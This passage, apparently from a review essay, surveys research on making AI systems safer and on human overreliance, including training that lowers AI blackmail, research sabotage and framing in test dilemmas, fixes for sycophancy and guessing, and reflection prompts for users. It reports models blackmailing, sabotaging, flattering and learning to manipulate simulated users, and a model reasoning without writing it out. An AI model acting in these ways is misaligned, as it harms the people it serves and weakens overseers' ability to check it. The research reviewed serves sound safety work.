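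This is good evidence that developers can reduce blackmail by changing a model's training data. It doesn't show that science fiction caused the blackmail, since good examples might help regardless of the cause. Testing that would mean training a model without the science fiction and seeing whether it still used blackmail.

The evidence for a gap in safety training is somewhat better. In one scenario, the model misbehaved more when it played an AI that wasn't named Claude, which suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. Misbehaviour also kept falling during a later stage of training, which would be odd if such training had caused it. But that stage used only exercises in avoiding harm, so the decline counts against the first explanation more than the second.

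A failed repair is no easier to interpret. If owners keep sending invalid notices despite a warning, misplaced trust may still be the cause, because the warning may have been too weak to change it.

### Training for the test

To stop a model from misbehaving in a test, Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI could reach its goal by unethical means and chose not to. They then compared other kinds of training data, using Claude Sonnet 4 and measuring the average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

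| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI reasons about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises people on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads. The last row is surprising because the training conversations looked little like the test. In those conversations, the AI had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own. A person asked it for advice, for instance about a goal they could reach by breaking a rule, and it gave a thoughtful answer.

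Training on advice also carried over better to new situations. In a separate automated audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall score, while training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues point out that narrow training can be worse than useless for safety, because it removes the warning sign but leaves most of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like the test's, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

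The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without that step misbehaviour rose to 19%, close to where it started. So the topic of the conversations can't explain the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues think the model learned principles from the explanations, though they acknowledge they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

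The same thing could happen with leases. A developer might train a model on thousands of contracts in which a later clause limits an earlier one, and the model might stop missing clause 14. But the developer couldn't tell from a test made up of leases whether the model would also notice an exclusion at the back of an insurance policy.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement rather than a measured rate, and it doesn't rule out the successes. But Anthropic had already applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every Claude model since Opus 4.5, so the problem evidently persisted despite them.

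Both documents are mainly about models that act badly rather than reason badly about a fair question, and their tests had no real users. The tests show that training can change a model's conduct, but other experiments are needed to show whether it can also change guessing and flattery.

### Can training reduce guessing and flattery?

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that invented and tested ways to train other models. The agents had ten problems to fix in small open models, including sycophancy, hallucination and hiding uncertainty.

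The agents had three to five tests for each problem and scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

improvement = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model resists users' false beliefs 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the training has achieved half of the possible improvement. The researchers combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that achieves 90%, 90% and 10% of the possible improvement on three tests has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If a method achieves no improvement on one test, its overall score is zero.

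For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and, in almost all cases, in longer simulated conversations. When the agents had only one test to aim at, the improvement didn't carry over, which agrees with Kutasov and colleagues' finding on narrow training.

To limit damage to other abilities, the researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. They counted a drop as clear only if the 95% confidence intervals before and after training didn't overlap, so a small loss could pass. These three tests might also miss a model that had become tiresome to use, for example because it hedged in ordinary conversation or refused to accept a valid correction. Each agent's best method was the top scorer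 among many, so its scores on the agents' own tests probably overstate how well it works.

Abstaining has a more obvious drawback, because a model that declines to answer will sometimes withhold a right answer. In an experiment by Kalai and colleagues, models answered twice and declined if their answers disagreed. By a rough estimate, for every right answer lost, this check removed about two wrong ones with Gemini 3 Pro, two and a half with Grok 4, three with Claude Opus 4.5 and four with GPT-5. That is a good trade if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right one does good. The check also requires no retraining, although the model has to generate two answers instead of one.

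### Making people think before they accept

The best-known remedy on the user's side is the cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can continue. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name a second possible diagnosis before settling on the first. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such steps reduced overreliance on an AI more than explanations did, but people tended to dislike the steps that worked best.

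Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared several versions with 214 people in Britain and the United States. Each person did five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. For each task, everyone saw the same plan and draft by GPT-4o. Three of the five plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), and the draft repeated it.

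People first rated how ready the draft was. Then, depending on their group, they did one of four things:

- 45 people chose a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it.
- 50 people picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- 59 people did both.
- 60 people just clicked a button to proceed.

Finally, they rated the draft again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers measured overreliance on the three faulty drafts and underreliance on the two good ones.

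Asking about assumptions led to the least overreliance, and asking "what if" led to the most. The difference was statistically significant, and the published effect size implies a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. But neither group differed significantly from people who just clicked the button. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports. The test also treated each person's three judgements of faulty drafts as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

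A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, may be more favourable but is hard to interpret. It reports 33% accuracy for the assumptions group and 52% for people who had no question, the reverse of the order in the main results. It also reports that people did better on the faulty drafts, whereas they did worse on them in the main results. The most likely explanation is that this analysis counted wrong judgements instead of right ones. If so, the question cut wrong judgements from 52% to 33%, a substantial benefit. Even then, one test in the analysis finds a clear difference between the two groups and another doesn't.

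The drawbacks seem modest. People in the four groups reported similar mental effort overall, and the assumptions group rejected good drafts least often, though that difference could be due to chance. But an extra question takes time, and these people were paid £12.50 an hour, with a possible bonus for good feedback, whereas someone in a hurry to cancel a lease might click the first option.

The question could work well for the lease. If the chatbot planned to find the cancellation clause and apply its notice period, an owner who looked for the assumption might realise that the plan relied on a single clause. Imagining what would happen if that step failed is less likely to lead the owner to clause 14.

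Users rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful version, although it did not significantly reduce errors. A company that chose its safeguards by user ratings would therefore pick this longer version. Users in OpenAI's trial similarly favoured a more sycophantic GPT-4o.

People may also be limited in what they can learn by inspecting a plan. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models leave more of their reasoning unwritten, the text that people inspect may not include the step that went wrong.

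### Showing doubt

An alternative to an extra question is to show people how uncertain the model is, so that they know when to look harder. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. A general warning might lead users to check a random 25 answers, which would catch 5 errors. If a display instead marked 20 answers as doubtful, 12 of them wrong, users who checked those 20 would catch 12 errors. If users rejected those answers instead of checking them, they would lose 20 right answers with the warning but only 8 with the display.

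These numbers are invented, but they fit two findings about real users. Matching a model's wording to its internal confidence helps users spot wrong answers, and general warnings have weak and mixed effects.

Even users who had been warned sometimes spiralled into false beliefs in Chandra and colleagues' simulation. The closest Jones and colleagues came to testing user training was telling people afterwards whether the AI had been right. This feedback can backfire by making people too trusting of an assistant with a good record.

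### How many errors get through?

A model's test scores can't be compared directly with ratings of trust. The most useful common measure is how many errors reach the final decision, and a few experiments come close to measuring that.

| Repair | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o instead of Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong final answers by real users | 5 to 9 points fewer |
| Training Llama 3.1 8B to wait for missing facts | Wrong final answers on school mathematics, simulated user | 55% down to 28% |
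| A second model restates the conversation for GPT-5.2 | Points lost on four kinds of task, simulated user | 51.5% down to 27% |
| An automated checker instead of a person | Dangerous commands let through | 86% down to 11% |
| A question about assumptions | Wrong judgements of a draft by real users | Perhaps 52% down to 33% |

The first row comes from Chang and colleagues, the second from Chen, Wu and Leskovec, the third from Liu, Zhu and colleagues, the fourth from Anthropic's study of coding agents and the last from Ghosh and colleagues. The studies used different tasks and kinds of error, so their results can't be used to rank the repairs. Two of the largest improvements also involved simulated users, who are more cooperative than people.

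In the first row, most of GPT-4o's lead over Llama disappeared once people were involved, and the improvements in the second and third rows might shrink in the same way. This is less of a risk for a checker that blocks commands, because its success doesn't depend on how anyone reads an answer. But it may also block some commands that the user needs.

On this evidence, fixes that don't rely on the user's attention look stronger, at least when a program can detect the error. They work on every request, whereas a tired person may skip a question or ignore a sign of doubt. The case for changing users' behaviour is better when only the user has the missing information, as when the owner pastes in one page of a lease. Even then, it may be easier to train the model to ask for the rest.

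Researchers could compare the two repairs directly by randomly assigning people to the old or the improved model, with or without the extra question, and counting wrong final decisions in each of the four groups. This would also show how much the two repairs overlap.

### Designs without a trial

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose "Relational Reflective Intelligence," a layer of software around the model. It would look for signs of the three traps they describe, such as mistaking a fluent answer for a fact, and insert a short step for reflection when it found them. It would also record the assumptions and conflicts that came up, so that someone could later see how the person and the model reached their conclusion.

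They say this would work without retraining the model or slowing people down. So far it is only a design, and Ghosh and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. One prompt for reflection did worse than another, and using both was not clearly better than using one. A trial would need to show that the software interrupts people at the right moments and that fewer errors reach their decisions. A longer record of someone's reasoning wouldn't be enough, since a person can write down a bad assumption and still act on it.

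Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, would change the training instead. Ordinary training on human feedback scores one reply at a time. They want developers to reward the whole exchange, so that the model aims for the highest total of

r(situation, what the person does, what the AI does; everything that came before)

added up over every step. The letter r stands for the reward, which would depend on the joint result. A reply that asks for the rest of the lease might annoy the owner and score badly on its own, but it would earn its reward later if the owner avoided an invalid notice.

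The proposal also sets a demanding standard for teamwork, since the person and the AI together must do better than either would alone. If an owner reads leases correctly 60% of the time and the model 80%, the pair would have to exceed 80%. Many participants in the medical and radiology experiments did not meet that standard.

The paper is a research agenda that grew out of a workshop with 70 participants in September 2025. The barrier participants mentioned most often was the lack of a good theory of how people and AI interact. Training on whole exchanges also requires many of them, which would tempt developers to use simulated users, and these differ from real people in the habits that matter. The choice of reward is also risky, because a model can influence what the person does next. If the reward depended on whether users were satisfied at the end, the model might learn to manipulate them,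 as Williams and Carroll's models did with simulated users. Rewarding correct decisions would be safer, but someone would have to know which decisions were correct.

### Who can make the repair?

Only the developer can retrain a closed model such as Claude or GPT-5. A company that builds a product on it can write the instructions, add a step that checks the answers, show users how uncertain an answer is or require a second person's approval. The café owner can paste in the whole lease, ask without suggesting an answer and look up the clause, but can't do much about a model that misses clause 14 every time.

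The European Union's AI Act divides the work in a similar way for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so people can oversee them effectively. Providers must build in the means of oversight or specify measures for the organisation using the system to carry out. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A general chatbot answering a question about an espresso machine wouldn't normally fall under these rules.

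Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies need to check which timetable is in force before relying on these dates.

Article 14 calls for awareness of automation bias but sets no limit on how many wrong answers people may accept. A provider could train overseers to recite the definition without changing what they approve. Planting known errors in the overseers' ordinary work, as Anthropic did with its coding testers, would show how many they catch.
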